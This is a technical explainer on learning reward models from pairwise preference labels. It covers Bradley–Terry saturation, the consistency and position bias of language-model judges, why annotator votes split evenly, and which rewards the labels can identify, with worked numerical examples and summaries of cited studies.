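All three judges rank the responses in the same order. With unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry model would estimate gaps of 2, 1 and 3 for the first judge and 8, 4 and 12 for the second. Both sets of ratios are right, but the model measures each gap in units of the judge's own noise, so it cannot distinguish a more consistent judge from one who cares more about the difference. With only 100 labels per pair, the model would probably fail to recover even the ratios for the second judge, because there is a 97% chance that this judge never prefers another response to A, which makes A's estimated lead infinite.

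*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which each response has its own average reward and noise level. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of both. The paper solves this by adding judgments of single responses against two fixed thresholds.

### What saturation does during training

The force with which a label pushes two rewards apart falls from 0.02 at a gap of 4 to 0.002 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10. Once the model has fitted a pair, the pair has almost no further influence, even if its reward gap is badly wrong.

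However, the force never reaches zero, so if the data are separated, the gap keeps growing more and more slowly. If each small training step moves the gap in proportion to the force, getting from 0 to 8 takes about 52 times as many steps as getting from 0 to 4. The size of the rewards therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the labels.

The size of the reward gaps matters in the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, where doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty β. In DPO, the implicit reward gap can go to infinity only if the model's probability of the rejected response goes to zero. With β = 0.1, even a gap of 4 multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

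Near-certain preferences also make other predictions unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example that amounts to comparing two good responses, A and B, through a bad one, C. A beats C 99% of the time, B beats C 98% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. Two trained models both predict B's win rate over C correctly, but one predicts that A beats C 99.99% of the time and the other predicts 98.01%. The first model then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts an even split. This happens because the predicted reward gap between A and B is the difference between their gaps over C, and near certainty, a change of one or two percentage points in win rate can move those gaps by several units.

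Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity occurs with any smooth, symmetric link that rises steadily from 0 to 1. They also tested for it by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the training examples, and they varied how often the second was preferred to the third. The model's preference between the first and third, which were never compared in training, swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, so the experiment supports the general warning more than the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli also found that rankings of three or more options are less sensitive in theory, but these cost more to collect.

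### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to compare responses. Such a judge can be nearly certain without a large reward gap. Under *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict every time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models with greedy decoding. Repeating 100 comparisons changed no verdicts, but swapping the order of the responses changed 19 to 47 of the verdicts, depending on the model.

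Twenty identical verdicts from a judge like this are one label copied 20 times, so the lower bound of 1.8, which assumes independent choices, doesn't apply. The verdict also may not reflect the responses. On pairs where swapping the responses changed the verdict, the original verdict matched the correct answer 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% on the other pairs.

A flip could still be informative. If a deterministic judge gives a fixed bonus to whichever response comes first, the verdict flips exactly when the reward gap is smaller than the bonus, so a flip indicates a near tie. But Shaik and colleagues note that the effect of position may differ between comparisons, in which case a flip gives little information about the gap.

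Newer models seem to have less of this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that swapping the order changed more verdicts than simply repeating the comparison, by 37 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for five models from 2026. The problem may be worse with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

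Consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98% of its verdicts on pairs from public preference datasets but agreed with the datasets' labels only 76% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent labels for a pair agree 98% of the time only if the responses' rewards differ by about 4.7. The differences in these datasets were probably much smaller, since the researchers warn that some rejected responses may be as good as the chosen ones.

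Not all language-model judges are this consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 29 comparisons 50 times each with two older OpenAI models at their ordinary level of randomness. About 30% of the comparisons got the same verdict every time, but in 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that some verdicts changed between runs even with the randomness setting at zero.

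Yagubyan also had the judges score each response separately. The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, although the same judges often picked a clear winner in direct comparisons. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate small or nonexistent differences. But the scoring scale may hide real ones, because there is little room above 9.4.

Other judges also give scores close to the top of the scale. *ConVAWG* (2026), which evaluates synthetic dialogues, collected 171,155 ratings from four judges, and 57.5% were exactly 5 out of 5. Two independent draws from this distribution would both be 5 about a third of the time. How often judges give such high scores depends on the judge and the instructions. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems scores near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more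 of the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that on one scale the share of maximum scores ranged from 14% when the evaluation was in Chinese to 39% when it was in Japanese.

### Remedies and their limits

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a language model's yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit reduction of the probabilities behind it. A developer can train on those probabilities instead, as *soft labels*. A probability q for the first response counts as a fraction q of a win, much as a tie can count as half a win. The loss is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is log[q/(1 − q)], which is finite unless q is exactly 0 or 1. A soft label of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.2, and one of 0.99 gives 4.6.

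Soft labels help only if their probabilities are informative. Lukassen and colleagues tested *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. One of them, Solar Decide, gave its choices an average probability of 90% but was right in only 67% of cases. A choice probability of 67% corresponds to a reward gap of just 0.7. For judges that reason in writing first, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the probabilities at the verdict don't show which other verdicts the model had considered. By then, the written reasoning has usually determined the answer.

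Soft scores can also break ties at the top of a rating scale. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of scoring 9 and a 40% probability of scoring 8, and gives another response 90% and 10%. The most likely score is 9 for both, but the averages are 8.6 and 8.9. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to produce a probability distribution over scores from 1 to 9. Using the most likely score instead of the average reduced performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced too many ties. Averaging can't separate two responses if the judge is certain that both deserve the top score.

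Another option is a margin loss, which replaces log σ(Δ) with log σ(Δ − m), where m is larger for stronger preferences. For a pair whose reward gap Δ is already 4, setting m = 3 raises the gradient with respect to Δ from 0.02 to 0.27. However, the developer has to choose m, and a unanimous pair still has no finite optimal gap. In tests on role-play conversations, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that a margin raised a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on pairs from 70.4% to 71.0% with one training set and from 73.8% to 75.3% with a larger one.

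Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" can provide the information for choosing m, but the top grade saturates too. If annotators use "much better" for every gap above 3, gaps of 4 and 8 get the same label. Labelling each response as good, normal or bad likewise doesn't distinguish between responses in the same category. The paper's method uses these labels and reached 75.8% on the larger training set, only half a point above the margin loss. It did better on tests of whether the top-scoring response was good and the lowest-scoring one bad, which is close to what the extra labels trained it to do.

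The most direct way to address the problem is to use harder pairs, in which the responses are closer in reward. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 8. If annotators compare them directly 400 times, there is an 87% chance that every label agrees, which makes the estimated gap infinite. If the developer instead finds three responses spaced evenly between them and collects 100 labels for each of the four steps, the estimate of the total gap has a standard error of about 0.6. This only works if suitable responses exist and the judge is equally noisy at every step. If the judge is deterministic, the labels within each step will all agree, so they still won't show how large the gap is.

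The order of the responses is also most likely to decide the verdict on harder pairs. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes a consistent preference for one position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, with twice as many queries. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) instead reports pairs with contradictory verdicts as unresolved, because averaging would make them look like ordinary ties and they would enter the training data as evidence that the two responses are equally good.

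## Even splits that hide a real difference or a real disagreement

A user asks a chatbot to explain a rental contract, and 200 annotators compare two explanations. Each explanation gets 100 votes. At least five things could have produced this result:

- Near tie: the explanations are about equally good, and small strengths and weaknesses tip each annotator one way or the other.
- Indifference: annotators see no difference that matters to them and pick one because the form requires it.
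- Random clicking: annotators don't read the explanations.
- Hidden difference: one explanation gets the notice period wrong, which could cost the user a month's rent, and nobody notices.
- Opposed groups: half of the annotators strongly prefer the longer explanation because it is thorough, and half strongly prefer the shorter one.

A Bradley–Terry model estimates a reward gap of zero in all five cases. That is about right for a near tie or indifference. Labels from random clicking carry no information about the gap, although a pair with a clear winner would split evenly only if nearly everyone clicked at random. In the last two cases the gap is large, but either annotators missed it or it has opposite signs for different people.

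### Differences that annotators miss

Xing's formula for inattentive annotators, σ(η + βΔ), also covers missed differences, because attention can vary from pair to pair. If p is the probability of choosing the first response, the log-odds are

log[p/(1 − p)] = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the reward gap an annotator would see after taking in everything relevant and judging by the intended criterion. The multiplier β represents attention. It is never negative, and it is high when the difference is easy to spot and close to zero when finding it takes a lot of work. The default η is a lean that doesn't depend on Δ and can come from position on the screen or a familiar format. With η = 0 and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

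A gap of 4 with β = 0.02 and a gap of 0.08 with β = 1 both give the better response 52% of the votes. Xing describes the first pair as hard because the gap is hidden, and the second as hard because the responses are close. A default can also hide a difference that annotators partly notice. If the correct explanation of the contract is better by Δ = 2 and β is 0.5, but the wrong one sounds more confident, which adds a default of η = −1, the log-odds are zero and the votes split evenly in expectation. More labels of the same kind would not help, because their probabilities depend only on the total η + βΔ.

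If β is the same for every pair, it only rescales the rewards, but if it varies between pairs, the fitted model can rank responses wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. The table gives one version of Xing's example, in which responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and there are no defaults.

| Comparison | True gap | β | Share choosing the better response | Share predicted by the fitted model |
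|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

With unlimited labels and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks the second-best response first. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three shares, and when each pair is compared equally often, the fitted ranking follows each response's overall share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because it does so well against C.

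This could happen if B and C are nearly identical, so that a mistake in C stands out, while A takes a different approach that makes it hard to compare with either. The differences in attention must be large. If the log-odds are small and β is the same for both of A's comparisons, B overtakes A only when β for B against C is more than four times as high. The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If nobody compared B with C, the fit would correctly put A first but would rate B and C as equal.

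The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. Xing's annotator maximises the expected payoff from the choice minus κ times the amount of information gathered. The log-odds of choosing one side then equal its payoff advantage divided by κ, plus a term for the annotator's overall tendency to choose that side. So β is 1/κ, and it falls as information takes more effort to gather.

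But this solution holds for one particular state of the facts. It doesn't give the average probability over all the states an annotator considers possible, and it fails if the annotator already knows which response is better. Xing therefore presents the formula as motivated by the theory, not derived from it. The formula is exact in one case, where the facts are fixed but unknown to the annotator, the payoff matches the intended criterion, and the best strategy leaves some chance of either choice. Even then, η can't be chosen freely, because the annotator's expectations and the cost of information determine it.

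Some evidence suggests that β varies between people. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that the slope relating choices to the true gap ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across the 25 participants. But the reversal requires β to vary between pairs, and if a developer assigns annotators to pairs at random, differences between people should mostly average out. The reversal is therefore possible but has not been measured in reward models.

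Missed differences don't necessarily cause disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to study how annotators read responses before choosing. Annotators who read less of a response did not disagree more with others, although re-reading was associated with agreement. One possible reason for the first result is that people who skip the same paragraph can still agree. Annotators may therefore miss a real difference as easily when the vote is lopsided as when it is even.

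### Annotators who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator was following.

Suppose half of the annotators have a reward gap of +3 between the long and short explanations of the contract, and the other half have a gap of −3. Annotators in the first group choose the long one 95% of the time and those in the second group 5% of the time, so the pooled labels split evenly. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 50% of the time, but an annotator who labels the pair twice makes the same choice 91% of the time (0.953² + 0.047²). If the explanations were nearly tied for every annotator, that figure would be about 50%.

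This calculation gives each annotator their own Bradley–Terry model, in which choices are random, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) do in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead assume that, once the context is fixed, annotators always choose the response they value more, so they would repeat every choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another response. This rule, which also put B first in Xing's example, ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority needs the information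 badly. Training on everyone's labels teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though including it would do more good on average.

The test with real data used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which came from annotators given different instructions. A reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so on 4%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

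The researchers then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. From the text, one version could explain 0.89 of the variation for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the combined data. The drop correctly indicates that something is missing from the inputs, but not what, because the researchers' definition of hidden context also includes random error in an annotator's judgment.

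### Diverging preferences in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examines how often annotators disagree, and why, in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five). It counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better than the other.

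Three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers conclude that over 75% of disagreements reflect individual tastes or ambiguous prompts rather than annotators' mistakes.

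That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask annotators for their reasons or have them label a pair again. Many pairs differ in length, including pairs on which people click at random. People who want the same thing also often disagree. If each annotator picks the better response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a shared reward gap of 1.4, four annotators will not all agree on 59% of pairs.

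Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' predicted rewards identifies diverging pairs, where annotators preferred different responses. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes in MultiPref scored 0.46, slightly below the 0.50 expected by chance. A model trained on all the individual labels to predict a mean and a variance for each reward scored 0.62. A language model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs with a clear shared preference, but in only 43% of pairs that most annotators considered tied. Some of its choices on diverging pairs may be reasonable, since a 3–1 vote counts as diverging but still has a favourite.

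*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two pools of annotators in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. The pools disagreed substantially about individual pairs, yet they ranked the dataset's six language models identically. The paper attributes much of that stability to the small number of models, and finds that the same amount of disagreement would have an 86% chance of changing a ranking of ten models. The labels therefore depend on who gives them, but the comparison doesn't show whether the experts noticed more or wanted something different.

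In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called it "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. For a forced choice, 68% agreement would correspond to a reward gap of 1.4, whereas gaps of ±3 produce 91%. Agreement on forced choices may be somewhat higher than 68%, because the study counted a tie in the second session as a change.

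Ten people are too few to settle how stable preferences usually are. The study also can't show how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, because each participant judged different questions. Measuring that would require several people to label the same pairs, and at least some of them to do so twice.

### Four observations and what they separate

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe a pair by three quantities: the average direction of preference, the lasting disagreement between annotators (τ), and how often annotators would have chosen neither response if the form had allowed it (α). Repeated anonymous forced choices determine only the average direction. An even split could therefore come from a uniform population of noisy annotators, from two groups that permanently disagree, or from people who have no preference and choose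 at random.

Repeats isolate the lasting part. If D₁ is how often two different annotators disagree and D₂ is how often an annotator disagrees with their own earlier label, then

D₁ − D₂ = τ/2

For the groups at +3 and −3, D₁ is 50% and D₂ is 9%, so τ is 0.82. If everyone flips coins, both are 50% and τ is zero. A small sample can show the difference. If 20 annotators each label a pair twice, the chance that at least 15 of them give the same answer both times is 2% if they flip coins and 99% if they belong to the opposed groups. The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent will look as if they have a strong opinion.

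The table applies this to the five explanations, assuming forced choices and no habits such as always clicking on the left. Each percentage is the chance that a second label matches the first.

| Explanation | Same annotator repeats | Another annotator labels | Order is swapped | More time or expertise | Can forced choices on this pair single it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 50% | 50% | Still even | Still close to even | No |
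| Indifference | 50% | 50% | Still even | Even, unless a difference comes to light | No |
| Random clicking | 50% | 50% | Still even | A careful reader may find a winner | No |
| Hidden difference | 50% | 50% | Even, unless position masked the difference | Votes move to the better response | No |
| Opposed groups | 91% | 50% | Each person keeps their choice | Little change | Yes, with repeats |

Near ties, indifference, random clicking and hidden differences all produce labels that look like fair coin tosses. Forced choices on the pair cannot separate these four explanations as long as the same kind of annotator works under the same conditions, but changing the conditions can. Adding a tie button reveals α, which helps identify indifference. Labels on other pairs expose random clickers, because they pick each response about half the time even when one is obviously better. A hidden difference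 shows up only when someone has the time or knowledge to find it.

Reversing the order of the responses when repeating a comparison helps distinguish real disagreement from a habit of choosing one side. Suppose every annotator always chooses the response on the left, and each response appears there for half of them. The votes split evenly. If the annotators see the pair again in the same order, they all repeat their choices, just as two firmly opposed groups would, but if the order is reversed, they all switch. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined the two checks by showing annotators the same pairs again after a long delay in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. This figure doesn't carry over to preferences because the annotators were rating similarity, and a changed rating could come from either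 the delay or the new order.

Even stable disagreement between annotators can have different causes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will choose consistently. Clearer instructions would resolve this kind of disagreement, but people who really want different things might need different responses.

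An even split can also have more than one cause. Half of the annotators might prefer a contract explanation written as a list and the other half one written in paragraphs, with neither group noticing that one of them gives the wrong notice period. Asking the same annotators again would suggest a pure difference in taste, but if a lawyer pointed out the error, every vote might move to the same side.

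### Does a shared reward model need the distinction?

A developer who trains one reward model for everyone could object that the five cases may as well be treated alike. The model has to give each response a single reward, and an even split suggests giving both the same one. This is right for groups at +3 and −3, since the average gap is zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues also support the objection more generally by proving that the fitted model ranks responses by their average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response.

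The objection fails when one side cares more than the other. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of users. One group values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another at 0, 1 and 4, and the last at 0, 1 and 0. On average, long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 and medium ones are worth 1. But under the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, while long and short ones split evenly. Every comparison looks like a tie, and the fitted model ranks medium summaries very slightly ahead even though they have the lowest average value.

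Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels cannot in general reveal the ranking by average reward. Knowing which labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction. They also tested a method that requires a label from every type of user, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and this method agreed on 93.9%. A gain of about four percentage points may not justify the extra labels, so the objection holds up fairly well in that test.

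*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), however, examines the worst case, comparing the highest average utility a language model could achieve with what a training method delivers. For RLHF and DPO, the ratio between the two can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices reflect their preferences, or even without limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a language model whose responses would not lose a vote against those of any rival, has a much smaller worst-case loss using the same anonymous comparisons. Part of the loss therefore comes from how the method combines the votes, and a developer can reduce it without finding out why each pair split.

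No way of combining votes can reveal a hidden difference. If the correct explanation of the contract is better by 4 but annotators split evenly, their labels give a reward model no basis for scoring it higher. Training then doesn't reward the language model for getting the notice period right, and if the wrong explanation also sounds more confident, the model may learn to produce the error. Xing therefore recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety. Another 200 votes from the same annotators would probably split evenly again, but a tenancy lawyer could find the mistake in a few minutes.

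## Which rewards the labels can tell apart

More labels reduce chance error, but they can't separate two sets of rewards that predict the same labels. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. To prove that it isn't, it's enough to find a different reward that gives the same choice probability for every pair in the data.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same data lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, we don't need to know whether 5 was added to every reward if adding it changes neither the labels nor the language model that training produces.

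### Connected comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of annotators prefer A to B, the gap between their rewards is log[p/(1 − p)]. These gaps add up. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's, then A's is 3 higher than C's, even if nobody compared A with C.

The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins each compared pair. If the graph is *connected*, meaning that lines lead from any response to any other, unlimited labels determine all the rewards up to one added constant. Otherwise, each separate piece has its own free constant, and the labels contain no information about which piece is better.

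With a limited number of labels, a connected graph doesn't guarantee a unique, finite estimate, because one group of items may win every comparison with the rest. Butler and Whelan's test detects this case, and L. R. Ford Jr. proved in 1957 that it is the only remaining obstacle. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states Ford's condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the item it beat. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that nobody can check this condition before seeing the results of the comparisons.

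Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's, B's is 2 higher than C's, and each of these pairs gets 10 labels. There is a 48% chance that at least one pair's labels are unanimous, which makes the fitted reward gap for that pair infinite. With 100 labels per pair, the chance is below 1 in 100,000. The rewards are identifiable in both cases, but 10 labels per pair are often too few to estimate them.

### A bridge made of random clicks

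Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Careful annotators compare A with B and C with D, and 73% choose the better response in each pair. The only people who compare B with C click at random, so their labels split evenly.

The graph is connected, and with enough labels Ford's condition holds too. A Bradley–Terry model will therefore return finite rewards, with B and C equal, and give no warning. But random clickers would have split evenly between B and C whatever the gap between their true rewards. If the developer knows that these labels are random, all three sets of rewards in the table fit them equally well.

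| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Another set that fits | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The labels show that A beats B and C beats D, but they can't show how the rewards of A and B compare with those of C and D. A comparison labeled only by random clicks doesn't link the two pairs.

Adding random labels can make the ordinary fit worse. Suppose random clickers also compare A with D, and all four pairs get equally many labels. The fit now gives A and C a reward of 0.47 and B and D a reward of 0, so it ranks C above B although B is better.

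This time the labels do show that something is wrong. Xing shows that a single set of rewards can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Going from A to B, C, D and back to A, they add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so no single set of rewards fits exactly. We can't tell from the sum which of the four comparisons is causing the mismatch. In the earlier case, with only the bridge from B to C, there was no loop to check.

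Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the total (measured in weighted squares), compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where chance alone caused the misfit. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The misfit is tiny, about 0.003 bits per vote. Varying attention could have caused it, as could pooling votes from many users and prompts.

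### Feature directions instead of items

In a reward model, directions in feature space take the place of items. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two sets of weights predict the same labels whenever they give the same reward difference for every labelled pair. The labels determine all the weights only if the feature differences between paired responses span the feature space.

Suppose that in every pair, one response scores one point higher than the other on both accuracy and length, and the difference in reward is always 1. Weights for accuracy and length of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all fit. Comparing short, accurate responses with long, inaccurate ones would distinguish between these weights, but not if the labellers clicked at random.

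Pukdee and colleagues measure both versions of the problem with a quantity they call *connectivity*. When each item has its own score, connectivity corresponds to the graph's Fiedler value, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. For a chain A–B–C–D with lines of weight 1, this value is 0.59, and deleting the line from B to C reduces it to 0. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when a direction is missing. A value just above zero means the rewards are identifiable but take many labels to learn.

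In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were. Very bad and very good ones both led to low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

Annotators nearly always compare answers to the same prompt, so the graph also splits into a separate piece for each prompt, unless features link them. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no label. This doesn't affect the reinforcement learning step, which compares answers to the same prompt. But a developer who discards every response below a fixed reward, or uses average reward to find topics that the chatbot handles badly, is relying on differences that the labels don't determine. Comparing answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would connect the pieces.

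### What the fitted reward measures

Pukdee and colleagues also ask what training recovers if nobody assumes a true reward to begin with. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits the choice probabilities exactly if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. The reward of a response is then

r(x, y) = log[p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)]

where p₊ is how often the response appears among the chosen ones and p₋ how often it appears among the rejected ones. If a stock apology makes up 1% of chosen responses and 4% of rejected ones, its reward is log(1/4), or −1.4.

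Preference labels can be made without an annotator. For example, a developer can take the chosen responses from a strong language model and the rejected ones from a weak one. The reward then measures how the two models differ, which may not match what people value. The independence condition can fail when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested what happens when no reward fits the choice probabilities exactly. They simulated two datasets with the same best-fitting reward, but a Bradley–Terry model could match the choice probabilities exactly only in the first. After 131,072 labels, the learned rewards were about equally close to the best-fitting reward, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points in the first dataset and 6.6 in the second. A learned reward can therefore be close to the best-fitting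 one and still predict people's choices poorly.

### Weaker assumptions about the link

So far we have assumed that the link function is known. The table shows what unlimited labels on a connected graph determine about the reward when we know less about the link function, ignoring the added constant.

| What is known about the link | What the labels determine |
|---|---|
| Logistic, with a known amount of noise | Every reward gap |
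| Logistic, with an unknown amount of noise | The ratios of the gaps |
| Logistic, with an unknown random-click rate | The gaps, if loops of comparisons include large enough ones |
| Increasing and the same for all pairs, but of unknown shape | The order of the responses and of the compared gaps |
| Possibly flat, at a different level for each pair | Nothing |

An unknown amount of noise leaves only the scale of the rewards open, and an unknown random-click rate ε has almost the same effect when gaps are small. The choice probability is then approximately

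p ≈ ½ + (1 − ε)Δ/4

so the labels reveal little beyond the product (1 − ε)Δ. A gap of 0.2 with no random clicks gives a share of 54.98%. A gap of 0.4 with half the clicks random gives 54.93%.

Large reward gaps can reveal the fraction of labels that are random clicks, ε. If half the labels are random, no response can win more than 75% of the time, so a pair in which one response wins 88% of the time rules that out. Loops of comparisons can help even without such a pair, because only the right value of ε makes the gaps add up. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 0.2, B's exceeds C's by 0.2, and nobody clicks at random. A developer who assumes ε = 0.5 would infer a gap of 0.404 for each of these pairs, but a gap of 0.835 between A and C instead of 0.808. The mismatch proves that the assumed ε is wrong, but detecting it at two standard errors takes about 300,000 labels per pair, so the random-click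 rate is identifiable only in theory when responses are nearly tied.

If the link is increasing but its shape is unknown, the labels still reveal more than the order of the responses. Suppose 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. If the same link applies to both pairs, B leads C by more than A leads B. Rewards of (3, 2, 0) and (11, 10, 0) for A, B and C would both fit. Adding more responses narrows the possibilities, because equal shares imply equal gaps, which can be used to measure larger gaps. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by the strength of preference determines the rewards up to a linear transformation. But if each pair has its own increasing link, a share of 70% no longer implies a larger gap than one of 60%, and the labels reveal only which response in each pair has the higher reward.

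### When the link may be flat

A link that is constant at one half for every pair predicts only even splits, so any clearly uneven vote rules it out. But if each pair can have its own constant link, these links can reproduce any set of votes, whatever the rewards are.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general version, which covers behaviour of any kind, not just preference labels. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a *planner*. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

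Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude such planners, because a reward of zero paired with a planner that ignores it is among the simplest explanations. Another explanation, about as simple as the true one, reverses both the reward and the planner. For preference labels, this would be an annotator who likes D most, then C, then B, then A, but always tries to pick the response they like less. The argument is partly informal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it.

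Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning a reward requires assumptions about how people choose, and that observation alone can't supply them. They add that people often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions. For labelling, it seems safe to assume that annotators don't deliberately choose the worse response, but they may well miss some differences that matter.

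### Reward, attention and defaults

Xing's model of inattention, in which the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, shows how much depends on that second assumption. If 73% of annotators prefer the first response, the log-odds are 1. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A modest difference, fully noticed |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | A large difference, mostly missed |
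| −2 | 0.5 | 2 | The popular response is worse but looks better |

Xing proves that any rewards, combined with any non-negative levels of attention β, can fit a whole dataset. Setting the default η for each pair to the observed log-odds minus βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward, reproduces every choice probability. If all defaults are zero, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will fit. A larger network wouldn't help tell these rewards apart, and a prior would only choose among explanations that fit the labels equally well.

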